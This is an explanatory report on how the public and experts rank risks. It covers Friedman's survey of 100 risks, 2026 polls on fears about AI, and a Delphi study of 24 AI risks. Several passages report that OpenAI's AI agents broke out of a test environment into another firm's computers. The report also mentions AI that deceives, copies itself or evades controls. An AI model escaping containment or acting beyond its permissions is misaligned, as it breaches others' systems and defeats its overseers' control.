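Friedman used the survey of 3,000 Americans and 100 risks to test whether errors like these drive public priorities, for example whether people want money spent on terrorism because they believe it kills a great many people. In some of the paired comparisons, respondents chose which of two risks had killed more Americans in the previous year, and Friedman checked their answers against recorded or estimated deaths. Respondents chose correctly 72% of the time, and only 8% of them were wrong more often than right. Across the 100 risks, perceived deaths correlated at 0.82 with actual deaths, measured on a logarithmic scale, which counts each tenfold increase equally. Republicans and Democrats were about equally accurate.

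These results are similar to those of the 1978 study, though they appear to refute it. When Lichtenstein and colleagues showed people pairs of causes of death, students chose correctly 71% of the time and members of the League of Women Voters 77%. The students' numerical estimates had a correlation of about 0.9 with the true figures. Lichtenstein and colleagues call those correlations deceptive because the death tolls covered a huge range. A person can get a high correlation just by knowing that cancer kills more people than lightning. The same caution applies to Friedman's 0.82, since the tolls in that list ran from zero to 666,000.

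Friedman and the earlier researchers therefore disagree mostly about whether this level of accuracy is good enough. Friedman argues that it is, because the gaps between risks are so large. He estimates that a voter would have to be wrong about deaths by a factor of about ten thousand for that mistake alone to make them favour spending on terrorism over road safety. When the death tolls of two risks differed that much, respondents picked the deadlier one more than 80% of the time.

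Friedman then tried to predict how highly respondents ranked each risk for federal spending, using their other judgements about it:

spending = 0.11 × harm + 0.41 × unfairness + 0.34 × responsibility + other terms

All the scores run from 0 to 1. Harm is the damage respondents thought the risk had done in the past year. Unfairness is how unfair the risk is to the people it harms, and responsibility is how much of a duty the federal government has to reduce it. If two risks differ only in unfairness, by 0.2, the formula predicts a gap of 0.08 between their spending scores. The same difference in harm alone predicts a gap of only 0.02.

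The weight of 0.11 probably understates how much harm matters, because the other terms include worry, potential for disaster and expected growth, which all overlap with harm. In a simpler model, Friedman used only harm, unfairness and responsibility, and their weights were 0.29, 0.48 and 0.37. Respondents also put cancer and heart disease, the two deadliest risks on the list, first and second for spending. Still, harm alone accounted for about a third of the variation in spending scores, while the three judgements together accounted for 83%. The table applies both models to four risks.

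| Risk | Actual spending score | Predicted from harm alone | Predicted from harm, unfairness and responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| Smoking | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Car accidents | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Artificial intelligence | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

Terrorism ranked 3rd for spending but 58th for harm. Adding judgements of unfairness and responsibility to the formula accounts for nearly all of the difference. For car accidents, those judgements hardly improve the prediction.

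These are correlations, and Friedman acknowledges that people who already want money spent on fighting terrorism may call terrorism unfair to justify that view. If respondents had also adjusted their answers about harm to fit their preferences, those answers should have been less accurate than they were. Answers about unfairness and responsibility can't be checked this way because they have no correct answer.

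### Where both findings hold

Friedman also tested whether news coverage affected respondents' answers, by counting newspaper articles about each risk in the two years before the survey. Respondents' answers about deaths were right 72% of the time for the 10% of risks with the most coverage, the same as for the whole list. Friedman takes this as a sign that heavy coverage does not generally distort people's sense of how deadly risks are, but calls the test rough.

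The share of correct answers is a weak test because it leaves out the direction of the errors. Coverage correlated at 0.48 with perceived deaths and 0.22 with actual deaths. Together with the 0.82 correlation between perceived and actual deaths, these figures imply a correlation of roughly 0.5 between coverage and perceived deaths after controlling for actual deaths. That is close to what Lichtenstein and colleagues found with one Oregon newspaper four decades earlier. Friedman's respondents ranked homicide 9th for deaths when it was 28th, and air pollution 63rd when the best estimate put it 6th. News coverage may well have biased their answers, but their overall ranking still broadly followed actual deaths.

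News coverage may also affect people's priorities without changing their beliefs about how many deaths each risk causes. Coverage correlated at 0.43 with judgements of unfairness and at 0.47 with judgements of government responsibility, and Friedman thinks news probably shapes those judgements. After reading about a bombing, people may still know that bombings are rare but be more convinced that the victims deserved protection.

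Even people who rank two death tolls correctly can choose a priority that they would drop if they knew the real numbers. The 1978 students who started from the motor vehicle figure thought that heart disease killed about 38 times as many people as tornadoes, when the true ratio was about 8,200. Suppose a voter shares their estimates of 688 tornado deaths and 25,900 heart disease deaths. She counts one tornado death as heavily as 50 deaths from heart disease, because people can do so little to avoid a tornado. She therefore gives tornadoes a weight of 688 × 50, or 34,400, and puts them ahead of heart disease, which has a weight of 25,900. With the true figures, the weights would be 4,500 for tornadoes and 738,000 for heart disease, so she would put heart disease first without changing her values.

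Paired comparisons cannot detect this kind of error. Friedman accepts that limit but argues that a general tendency to overestimate or underestimate risks could not explain why people's priorities differ from the harm each risk causes. That is true if people inflate every risk equally, but not if they underestimate the differences between risks, as the students did. An ordinary preference for protecting some victims over others can then outweigh an enormous difference in deaths. Friedman's results are good evidence that people set priorities largely by their values, but they do not show that people would keep the same priorities if they had better information.

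### AI in the 2017 survey

Friedman's list included artificial intelligence (AI) as one of the possible catastrophes that scholars had written about. The survey took place in June and July 2017, years before most people had used a chatbot. AI ranked 88th of 100 for total spending and 86th for an extra $1 billion. The table compares AI with four other risks for which Friedman found no recorded deaths.

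| Risk | Perceived deaths | Potential for disaster | Worry | Government responsibility | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 96 | 97 | 90 | 69 | 88 |
| Nuclear war | 98 | 5 | 7 | 1 | 21 |
| Biological terrorism | 85 | 9 | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| Cyberattacks | 90 | 28 | 19 | 4 | 17 |
| Asteroid collision | 99 | 85 | 95 | 83 | 97 |

People can evidently prioritize a risk that has caused few deaths. Respondents worried more about nuclear war than about car accidents, even though they knew that nuclear war had killed almost nobody the year before. They did not reason this way about AI, which they thought had less potential for disaster than choking or bicycle accidents.

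These ranks are too old to describe current opinion. They also treat AI as one broad item on a list limited to threats to life, so they leave out job losses and surveillance and do not separate fraud from loss of control. The survey does show how calling a ranking "accurate" can mislead. Respondents were right to place AI near the bottom for deaths in the previous year, but they would have been just as right if AI were harmless or if it were going to kill millions of people in 2040.

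Friedman gives reasons to expect people to know roughly how large ordinary risks are. People want to stay safe, they can ask doctors, and they can see what happens to those around them. Almost everyone knows more people harmed by cancer or car crashes than people killed by earthquakes. The differences between risks are also big enough to notice without statistics.

Some of this carries over to AI fraud. People have a reason to learn about it, and they may know a victim or get a call from a cloned voice themselves, although they will not always realise the caller used AI. Biased hiring software is harder to notice, because rejected applicants rarely learn why they were rejected. In that respect it resembles air pollution, which people rarely hear about as the cause of a particular death. Air pollution was the only one of Friedman's 100 risks that respondents misjudged in most comparisons.

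People can't learn how likely loss of control is from what has happened to people they know. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that when people think an event is too unusual for past cases to help, they try to imagine a story that leads to it. They judge the event very unlikely if they can't think of a plausible story, and probable if they find one compelling. The stories tend to be simple, and a compelling one makes it harder to think of others. Somebody who pictures AI danger as a robot uprising might dismiss it because the story seems silly, without considering a system that causes harm through its access to computer networks.

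Tversky and Kahneman offered these ideas as speculation and did not test them in the 1973 experiments. If the ideas are right, people could overestimate some risks and underestimate others. A film about an accidental nuclear war can make such a war seem more likely for a while. Tversky and Kahneman also cite research by the geographer Robert Kates on managers of flood-prone land, who seemed to worry only about losses as large as those from recent floods and so failed to prepare for anything worse. A public that has seen AI cause only fraud and embarrassing mistakes could similarly underestimate the risk of worse harm. A widely publicised incident could raise concern without changing the underlying risk much, or it could alert people to a danger they had missed.

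Cascades also spread more easily when people can't check what they hear against their own experience. A resident who has drunk the local water for 40 years has some evidence about its safety, even if poor. On loss of control of AI, most people have only the statements of others, including specialists, companies and campaigners. If concern about it rises quickly, people could be learning from informed sources or repeating one another. A poll that measures only how worried people are cannot show which.

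People can judge unfairness and government responsibility without knowing how many people a risk kills. In a follow-up survey, Friedman asked 500 Americans to explain their comparisons. When they called one risk more unfair than another, they more often mentioned that victims could not control their exposure or that someone had inflicted the harm deliberately. When they assigned responsibility to government, they more often said that the risk affected many people or that citizens needed public help to reduce it.

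Voice fraud fits the first pair of reasons fairly well, and loss of control fits the second. If Friedman's account holds for AI, people who accept that loss of control is possible should rank it as a high priority for government even when they think it unlikely. How high it should rank still depends on the odds. A voter who puts the chance at one in fifty when it is really one in fifty thousand, or the reverse, has made a thousandfold error that they cannot correct by checking official records of deaths.

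## Polls of what the public fears from AI

In Friedman's 2017 survey, AI was one of 100 listed threats to life. Pollsters now often ask about several AI risks at once, so readers can rank the answers. Most of these polls cover the United States, and many of the newest date from September and October 2026. By then, OpenAI had disclosed that some of its AI agents had broken out of a test environment and into another firm's computers during the summer. Leaders of AI companies had also called for slower development.

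### The order in autumn 2026

The research firm Ipsos surveyed 2,545 American adults for ABC News and The Washington Post on October 9–13, 2026. According to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 73% saw a "high risk" that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, 62% that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without it, and 54% that it would increase economic inequality. Human extinction came last, at 33%.

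Other pollsters found much wider concern about extinction around the same time. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, 73% of Americans were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) that "future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival." Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), from the same month, describes a poll in which about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk.

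These results are compatible. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% might call that risk "moderate" rather than high, and still be very concerned because the outcome is so bad. Quinnipiac's wording is also easy to agree with, since AI "could potentially threaten" human survival without ending it. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, takes the 73% to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk to humanity's survival. That is fair if "a risk" means any chance. But the 73% doesn't show that most Americans think extinction is likely, since only a third told Ipsos the risk was high.

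Quinnipiac also asked whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Humans using AI were chosen by 52% and autonomous agents by 33%, while 12% gave no opinion. Many of those who didn't choose autonomous agents may still worry about them. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 18, 2026) reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

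The top risk in the ABC poll, "AI hacking secure computer systems," could fall under either of Quinnipiac's two dangers. A criminal could direct an AI system to hack a bank, or an AI system could break in without anyone telling it to, as happened in the OpenAI incident. The 73% figure therefore gives an official little help in deciding whether to spend money on catching criminals or on keeping AI systems under control.

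A poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC came closer to asking about priorities. The Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. Most also gave high importance to limiting environmental harm and to economic growth, about half to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. Respondents rated each aim separately and did not have to choose between them, so the poll does not show whether they would fund human control or job protection first.

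### How the list and the question change the order

Privacy was not among the five risks in the ABC results. In April 2026, Fox News asked voters whether AI helps or hurts various parts of life, and privacy came out worst. Of those voters, 63% thought AI hurts privacy, 56% thought it hurts job creation and 42% thought it hurts the national economy (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*).

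Electricity ranked first when a poll offered a different list of concerns. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* cites a Politico poll in which 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% named blackouts and 21% named job losses. The same poll asked about local data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on, which may have made respondents think of power supplies. A pollster who left electricity off the list would not have found this concern. The list also split electricity into costs and blackouts, which together account for 53% of respondents, so the ranking understates electricity's lead over job losses.

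In a survey about technology in general, YouGov found that 84% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about its effect on misinformation, 83% about personal privacy, 79% about children's development and 76% about government surveillance. Only 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race. Hacking, privacy, electricity costs and misinformation have each come first in at least one poll, but the polls agree more on the lower ranks. Job losses came second or third in the three AI polls that listed them, and human extinction was well behind the other risks in both the ABC and YouGov results.

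Clearer Thinking, a website that publishes psychological research and tools, asked people to rate 16 AI concerns. The suffering of AI systems scored clearly below the other 15. A poll without that item would have ranked another risk last, even though nobody's opinion of that risk had changed.

How people are asked can also change the order of risks that appear on every list. The clearest example is the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, in which appeals about extinction came last. Two of the four authors, Trippenbach and Scala, work at the Seismic Foundation, and the team wanted to know which messages would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. They surveyed 1,063 Americans on October 20–21, 2025, and tested three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

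Each respondent answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Across the sample, each of the 18 messages appeared about 3,500 times, which is enough to score it fairly precisely. The scores for themes are less certain because each theme had only three messages. One mental health message, about a chatbot therapist that made someone doubt what was real, scored so low that it pulled down the score for its theme. Together, the other two mental health messages were picked as most compelling about as often as least compelling.

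Of the six themes, jobs ranked first overall and children second. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that abstract risks "fail to mobilize concern or action". The test is better evidence about action than about concern, because participants didn't rate how worried they were.

In Seismic's earlier rating survey, conducted in five countries in June 2025, 60% of respondents were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. In various polls, around 60% were concerned about losing control of AI. The three risks were almost level when people rated their concern, but jobs and existential risk were at opposite ends of the list in the message test.

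Jobs ranked first in the message test, but people in focus groups who cared a great deal about jobs rarely connected the danger to their own job with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A campaigner who chose jobs because of the test might find that worried workers enrol in courses instead of writing to their representatives. The test is even weaker evidence of which harm a government should reduce first, because a badly written message about a serious danger would score low.

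The answer format affects general attitudes too. The Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026 and let them say they were equally concerned and excited about AI. Roser reports that 37% chose this middle option, while 52% were more concerned and 9% more excited. Ipsos asked whether AI was good or bad for society without offering a middle answer, and 42% chose good and 57% bad. The negative share was similar in both polls, but the positive share was more than four times as high in the Ipsos poll. Pollsters can therefore say with some confidence that more Americans are negative than positive about AI, but their estimate of the positive share depends heavily on how they ask.

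### AI among other public issues

People who say in these polls that they are very worried about AI may otherwise hardly think about it. To test how salient AI is, Seismic's June 2025 survey asked about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland to compare it with other problems. They considered AI less important than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity, so general optimism does not explain its low rank.

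It is hard to say whether AI has risen in the public's ranking of issues in 2026. Polls show rising worry about AI, but worry about other issues may have risen faster. There are signs that people are paying more attention to AI. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that 69% of Americans had followed news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. The Associated Press describes data centres as prominent in major races before the November midterm elections. But people can follow a story or oppose a nearby data centre without considering AI the country's main problem.

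Asking the usual open question again could still miss part of the change. A truck driver who fears that self-driving lorries will take his job could answer "unemployment", and a family near a data centre could answer "electricity bills". Trippenbach and colleagues think people see AI as one of a wider set of pressures that make life less secure. If so, counting only answers that mention AI will understate how much it matters to voters, while counting every answer about jobs will overstate it.

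AI has also ranked fairly low among possible causes of human extinction. In an older YouGov poll about nine such causes, 70% of Americans thought nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, and 67% thought the same of a world war. For AI, 44% did, not far above the 36% for a global inability to have children. YouGov noted that the causes ranked somewhat differently by concern than by likelihood.

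### What changed, and when

Few pollsters have asked an identical question about AI for long, but YouGov has asked several times how concerned people are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". In April 2023, 46% of 20,810 American adults were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). That November, the figure was 43% of 1,989 adults. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports 36% from a survey of 1,110 adults in late 2024. Concern about extinction thus appears to have fallen for a year and a half after the first wave of warnings.

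Concern about AI ending humanity has risen among liberals but not among conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who are concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

YouGov polls a panel that people sign up to join, and Roser warns that such opt-in polls can be badly biased. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3% when Pew asked a randomly recruited panel. If the bias were constant, it would affect a trend less than a single figure, so the change among liberals is more believable than the exact 61%.

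Journalists have linked rising concern to events in summer and early September 2026, including the escape of OpenAI's agents and the resignation of a researcher at the AI company Anthropic who feared an existential threat. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* presents its results in the context of a week of warnings. In the American poll reported by Reuters, the share of respondents who said AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since pollsters first asked the question in March.

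That rise could be due to chance. The September poll had 1,277 respondents and a margin of error of 3 points. If the August poll had the same margin, the margin of error for the change between them is about 4.2 points (√(3² + 3²)), which is larger than the measured rise.

Polls from earlier in the year also make the summer a less convincing explanation for general pessimism. Xinhua's *Majority of Australians believe AI risks outweigh benefits* (2026) reports that most Australians polled by the Lowy Institute, a think tank, thought AI's potential risks to society outweigh its potential benefits. Gallup (2026), working with Bentley University, surveyed 3,270 Americans in May and found that attitudes had become less favorable after two years of improvement. The table compares these polls with Quinnipiac's two.

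| Survey and answer | Earlier | Spring 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowy Institute, via Xinhua: risks outweigh benefits | 52% (2024) | 64% (March) | 65% (November) |
| Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 31% (2025) | 39% (May) | – |
| Quinnipiac: more harm than good in daily life | – | 55% (March) | 53% (September) |

Nearly all of the measured increase came before the summer. Australian opinion moved 12 points between 2024 and March 2026 and one point afterwards. Quinnipiac found slightly less pessimism in September than in March, but the difference could be chance. Something other than the escaped agents must have worsened opinion earlier. One of several possible causes in the news was a wave of job cuts that companies attributed to AI. After those cuts, Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reported in June that 53% of Americans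 feared someone in their household could lose their job to AI.

Fear of extinction may have followed a different course from general pessimism. The YouGov figures show that it rose among liberals after 2023, but not when. Even if the increase came in September 2026, it would be hard to attribute to any one event, because the company leaders' warnings, the resignation, the reports about escaped agents and an election campaign all reached the public within a short period. Pollsters also tend to ask about a danger while it is in the news, so they may record a peak in concern and miss the decline that follows.

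Another reason for caution is that only liberals became more worried, although reports of the incidents were available to conservatives too. People may take their lead from politicians. ABC News notes that President Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax", and some conservatives may have discounted the warnings for that reason. Or the two groups may have read different news. A researcher could learn more by comparing people who happened to be interviewed just before an incident became public with similar people who were interviewed just after, because they would differ in little else.

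### Whether fear of extinction displaces other concerns

Some critics argue that extinction warnings distract the public from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. If they are right, each wave of warnings would push present harms down the concern ranking even though those harms had not diminished. Polls taken before and after a warning cannot test this well, for the reasons above, but an experiment can, because the researcher randomly assigns which stories people see.

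In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi report three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophic risks but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms, which worried them much more than existential risk did.

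This is good evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument, in which people have a fixed amount of worry and use it up on extinction. But participants saw only a single set of headlines, which is much less exposure than weeks of coverage in which editors choose one AI story over another. Participants could also become more concerned about one risk without becoming less concerned about the rest, whereas a legislature has limited time and a department has a limited budget. Warnings about extinction might therefore displace a hearing on biased hiring software even if the public remains just as concerned about it.

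The result also means that concern about extinction could rise without changing the order of risks. In the ABC poll, extinction ranked last, 21 points behind inequality, the next-lowest risk. To move extinction above inequality, warnings would have to add a great deal of concern about extinction and little about anything else.

### What a national ranking hides

Americans of different parties disagree more about some AI risks than about others. The table gives the share of ABC poll respondents who saw a high risk of each outcome.

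| High risk of | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People losing the ability to decide without AI | 62% | 68% | 63% | 55% |
| Greater economic inequality | 54% | 66% | 57% | 36% |
| Human extinction | 33% | 40% | 34% | 24% |

The parties are 30 points apart on inequality and 13 points apart on losing the ability to decide. A ranking for each party would still suggest that they agree, because these three risks are in the same order in every column. A legislator who read that 54% of the public saw a high risk of inequality might expect support from both parties, but nearly two-thirds of Republicans did not call the risk high. Majorities in both parties did see a high risk of hacking and of job losses.

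Party differences seem to be fairly recent. Clearer Thinking found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern, though conservatives were slightly less worried about inequality and discrimination. A University of Wisconsin–Madison report (2026), based on a survey from before the summer of 2026, also found that AI was not a polarised issue. But in September 2026, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious. Pew found a smaller gap in June, with 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans more concerned than excited. The wording may explain some of the difference between the two gaps, since a person can be more concerned than excited without thinking the risks very serious.

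Attitudes toward AI vary with political views outside the United States as well. In the British Social Attitudes survey, NatCen (2025) found that people with right-wing views were more positive about the balance of benefits and drawbacks in a range of AI uses.

Women and people on lower incomes tend to be more negative about AI. Seismic's five-country survey found both groups substantially more concerned than average about its harms. In the April Fox News poll (Fox News, 2026), 54% of voters with household incomes of $100,000 or more had a favourable view of AI, while 60% of women without a college degree had an unfavourable one. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that better-off people trust AI because they trust institutions in general, which have served them well.

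Demographic groups can be much less divided over particular risks. In the June Reuters poll, people of different ages, sexes and education levels were about equally likely to fear that AI would put someone in their household out of work. Similar majorities at every income level told Ipsos that AI posed a high risk of greater inequality. Income may therefore affect how much people like AI overall more than which of its effects they fear.

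Clearer Thinking's regression, which predicted each person's concern from demographics, explained 8% of the variance. The standard deviation among people with the same demographics is therefore about 96% (√0.92) of that in the whole sample. Two women of the same age and politics may differ in their worry about AI almost as much as two people chosen at random. Splitting a national ranking by group shows some of the disagreement that is lost in an average, but most of it is between people in the same group.

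Using AI does not necessarily reassure people. In YouGov's older poll on causes of extinction, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Frequent users may see more of what the tools can do, or people interested in AI may use it more and also read more warnings about it.

Concern about AI varies more between countries than between American political parties. *How People Around the World View AI*, a 25-country survey that Pew published in 2025, found that about half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 16% in South Korea. Xinhua reports that in a later Pew survey of more than 30 countries, Australians were among the most likely to be more concerned than excited, and 76% of them expected AI to mean fewer jobs over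 the next 20 years. In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities.

Comparisons of countries are easy to get wrong when the poll questions differ. Trippenbach and colleagues contrast a Reuters/Ipsos poll, in which 71% of Americans feared AI would permanently put too many people out of work, with a European survey in which over 60% viewed AI and robots in the workplace positively. They point to Europe's stronger labour protections. That may be right, but the two polls covered different things, and a European could welcome robots in a warehouse and still fear mass unemployment.

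People in lower-income countries have often heard much less about AI. In Pew's 25-country survey, around half of adults in the United States, Germany, France and Japan had heard or read a lot about it, but only 14% in India and 12% in Kenya. Pew asked about concern and excitement over AI as a whole, so its results do not show whether Kenyans worry more about jobs, fraud or loss of control. If a pollster asked them to rank those risks, many would be comparing dangers they had barely heard of, and the order and brief descriptions of the options could have an especially large effect on their answers.

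## Expert assessments of AI risks

Most people who answer polls about AI know it from the news and their own use of chatbots. Specialists know more, but how much more depends on the risk. Analysts can count recorded cases of some AI harms, but the most severe harms have never happened.

### Risks with and without a record

To estimate the risk of a common harm, analysts divide the number of accidents by the amount of exposure, such as flights or patient visits, multiply by the average loss, and adjust for anything that has changed. Online fraud nearly fits this method. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, up from $10.3 billion in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert on a panel of AI experts predicted the FBI's figure would reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI improves slowly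 and $70 billion if it improves rapidly. Not all of this crime involves AI, and many victims never report their losses, but researchers can check the predictions against the FBI's later figures.

For a harm that has never happened, the historical record sets only a loose upper limit on its yearly probability. Suppose AI has been in wide use for ten years without a catastrophe. Even if the chance of one were 26% a year, ten years without one would still occur about 5% of the time (0.74<sup>10</sup>). The record is therefore strong evidence only against yearly chances above 26%. It is also weak evidence about the eleventh year if that year's AI systems are much more capable.

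Analysts can instead break the event into steps. For an epidemic started with AI's help, they might estimate the chance that someone tries, that AI supplies the knowledge they lack, that they manage to make the pathogen, and that it spreads. Multiplying the four gives the overall chance, but it also multiplies the errors. If an analyst's estimate for each step is twice as high as it should be, the overall estimate will be 16 times too high.

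Specialists have to use their judgement where no data exist for a step. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs* (large language models, the technology behind chatbots) collected such judgements from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who have outstanding records at predicting events. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic killing over 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI met certain benchmarks, such as matching expert teams on a test of solving problems in virology experiments. Over five years, those yearly risks amount to about 1.5% and about 7%. Counting past epidemics cannot confirm these estimates, which are informed opinions.

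### The Delphi study of 24 risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, collected expert opinions on 24 AI risks. The team, based mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, ran a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which experts see the group's answers and may revise their own. It recruited 272 experts, of whom 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw charts of one another's ratings and anonymous comments explaining them. This feedback can clear up misunderstandings about what a risk includes, but it can also draw people towards the majority even without new evidence.

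Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that a risk might cause over five years. The levels covered ten kinds of harm, two of which appear below.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000–$1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million–$100 million |
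| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million–$10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments keep their existing practices and add no protections specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The next table gives the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

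| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

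"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that can deceive people, design weapons or copy themselves, whether the harm comes from a criminal, the system or an accident. "Competitive dynamics" means a race between companies or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. The categories overlap, since a terrorist's use of AI to design a bioweapon could fall under the first or the third. A race also causes other harms more than it is a harm in itself.

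Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. Five stayed above 10% with pragmatic mitigations: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm (12% each), and power centralization and inequality and unemployment (11% each). The estimate for competitive dynamics fell by about ten percentage points, but this doesn't show how much money spent on it would achieve, because each expert had to imagine the mitigations and nobody estimated what they would cost. Saeri and colleagues also note that a large risk has more room to fall.

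Only 0.05 points on a five-point scale separate the first-ranked risk from the fifth, so their order means little. The average also understates rare disasters, because the levels are evenly spaced from 1 to 5 while the losses grow about a hundredfold from one level to the next. For example, a risk with a 20% chance of catastrophe and an 80% chance of minor harm has an average severity of 2.6, below the 3.0 of a risk certain to cause substantial harm. Yet the risk with the lower score would kill at least 200,000 people on average, and the other fewer than 100.

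Of the risks the experts assessed, the closest to loss of control is AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human ones. They gave it about a 17% chance of catastrophe under business as usual, a higher chance than for false information, but it missed the top five because the ranking was by average severity. A ranking by chance of catastrophe would have put it higher.

### What counts as a catastrophe

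An expert could choose "catastrophic" for mass death, a loss of $100 billion, or an intangible harm such as a total surveillance state or the collapse of democracy worldwide. Experts may therefore have had different harms in mind for different risks, such as dictatorship when rating power centralization and deaths when rating weapons. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equally severe. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in gravity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

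The financial threshold is low compared with the threshold for deaths. Treating $100 billion as equal to a million deaths values each death at $100,000. The description of this level also included "economic collapse", although $100 billion is about 0.1% of the world's yearly output. An expert who relied on the dollar figure would have given a much higher probability than one who relied on the phrase "economic collapse".

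Even ordinary crime could come near the threshold. Under the institute's slow-progress forecast, the FBI will record $25 billion in cybercrime losses in 2026 and $35 billion in 2028, so losses over five years would exceed $100 billion. If AI was involved in most of those crimes, an expert who added up the yearly losses could call fraud a catastrophe without expecting any single disaster. The researchers had raised the threshold from $10 billion during pilot testing because some risks already did more damage than that every year.

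Raising the dollar threshold again, to $1 trillion, would probably lower the scores of risks that mainly cost money and leave the deadliest ones almost unchanged. Nobody can work out the new ranking from the published scores, because each expert gave one set of probabilities for all ten kinds of harm combined. The "18 of 24" result is good evidence that these experts see a serious chance of very large harm, but it does not mean they expect a million deaths from any of the 18.

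Michael Noetel, one of the researchers, gave the public a simpler account in a University of Queensland (2026) release, saying the experts saw at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes from AI within five years. That is true as a minimum, since the probability for AI as a whole cannot be lower than the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone. The total could be much higher, but adding up the 24 figures would count the same disaster several times, and the experts never estimated the combined probability. Noetel also listed governance failure among the experts' top priorities, although it was not among the five most severe risks.

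### Who counts as an expert

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. Their disagreement raised the question of what "expert" meant (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). The question is harder for AI because no single profession covers all its risks. A person who trains AI models may know little about epidemics or labour markets, and an economist may not know how a model could evade its developers' controls.

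Saeri and colleagues accepted anyone with two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or its governance. They sent 826 invitations to people on their own list or nominated by colleagues, and 163 of those people completed the survey. The other panellists came through professional networks or volunteered. Among panellists whose details are known, 45% worked at universities, 5% in government and 4% (nine people) at leading AI companies. About 79% were from Europe or North America.

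These criteria probably favored people who were already worried about AI. Someone who thinks the dangers of AI are exaggerated is less likely to spend two years working on them, or to volunteer for a long survey about them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists selection bias, framing and anchoring as general limitations of expert surveys. A separate survey covered a much larger group of 4,260 AI researchers. Recruiting only people who build AI would introduce other biases, including bias from a financial interest in its success.

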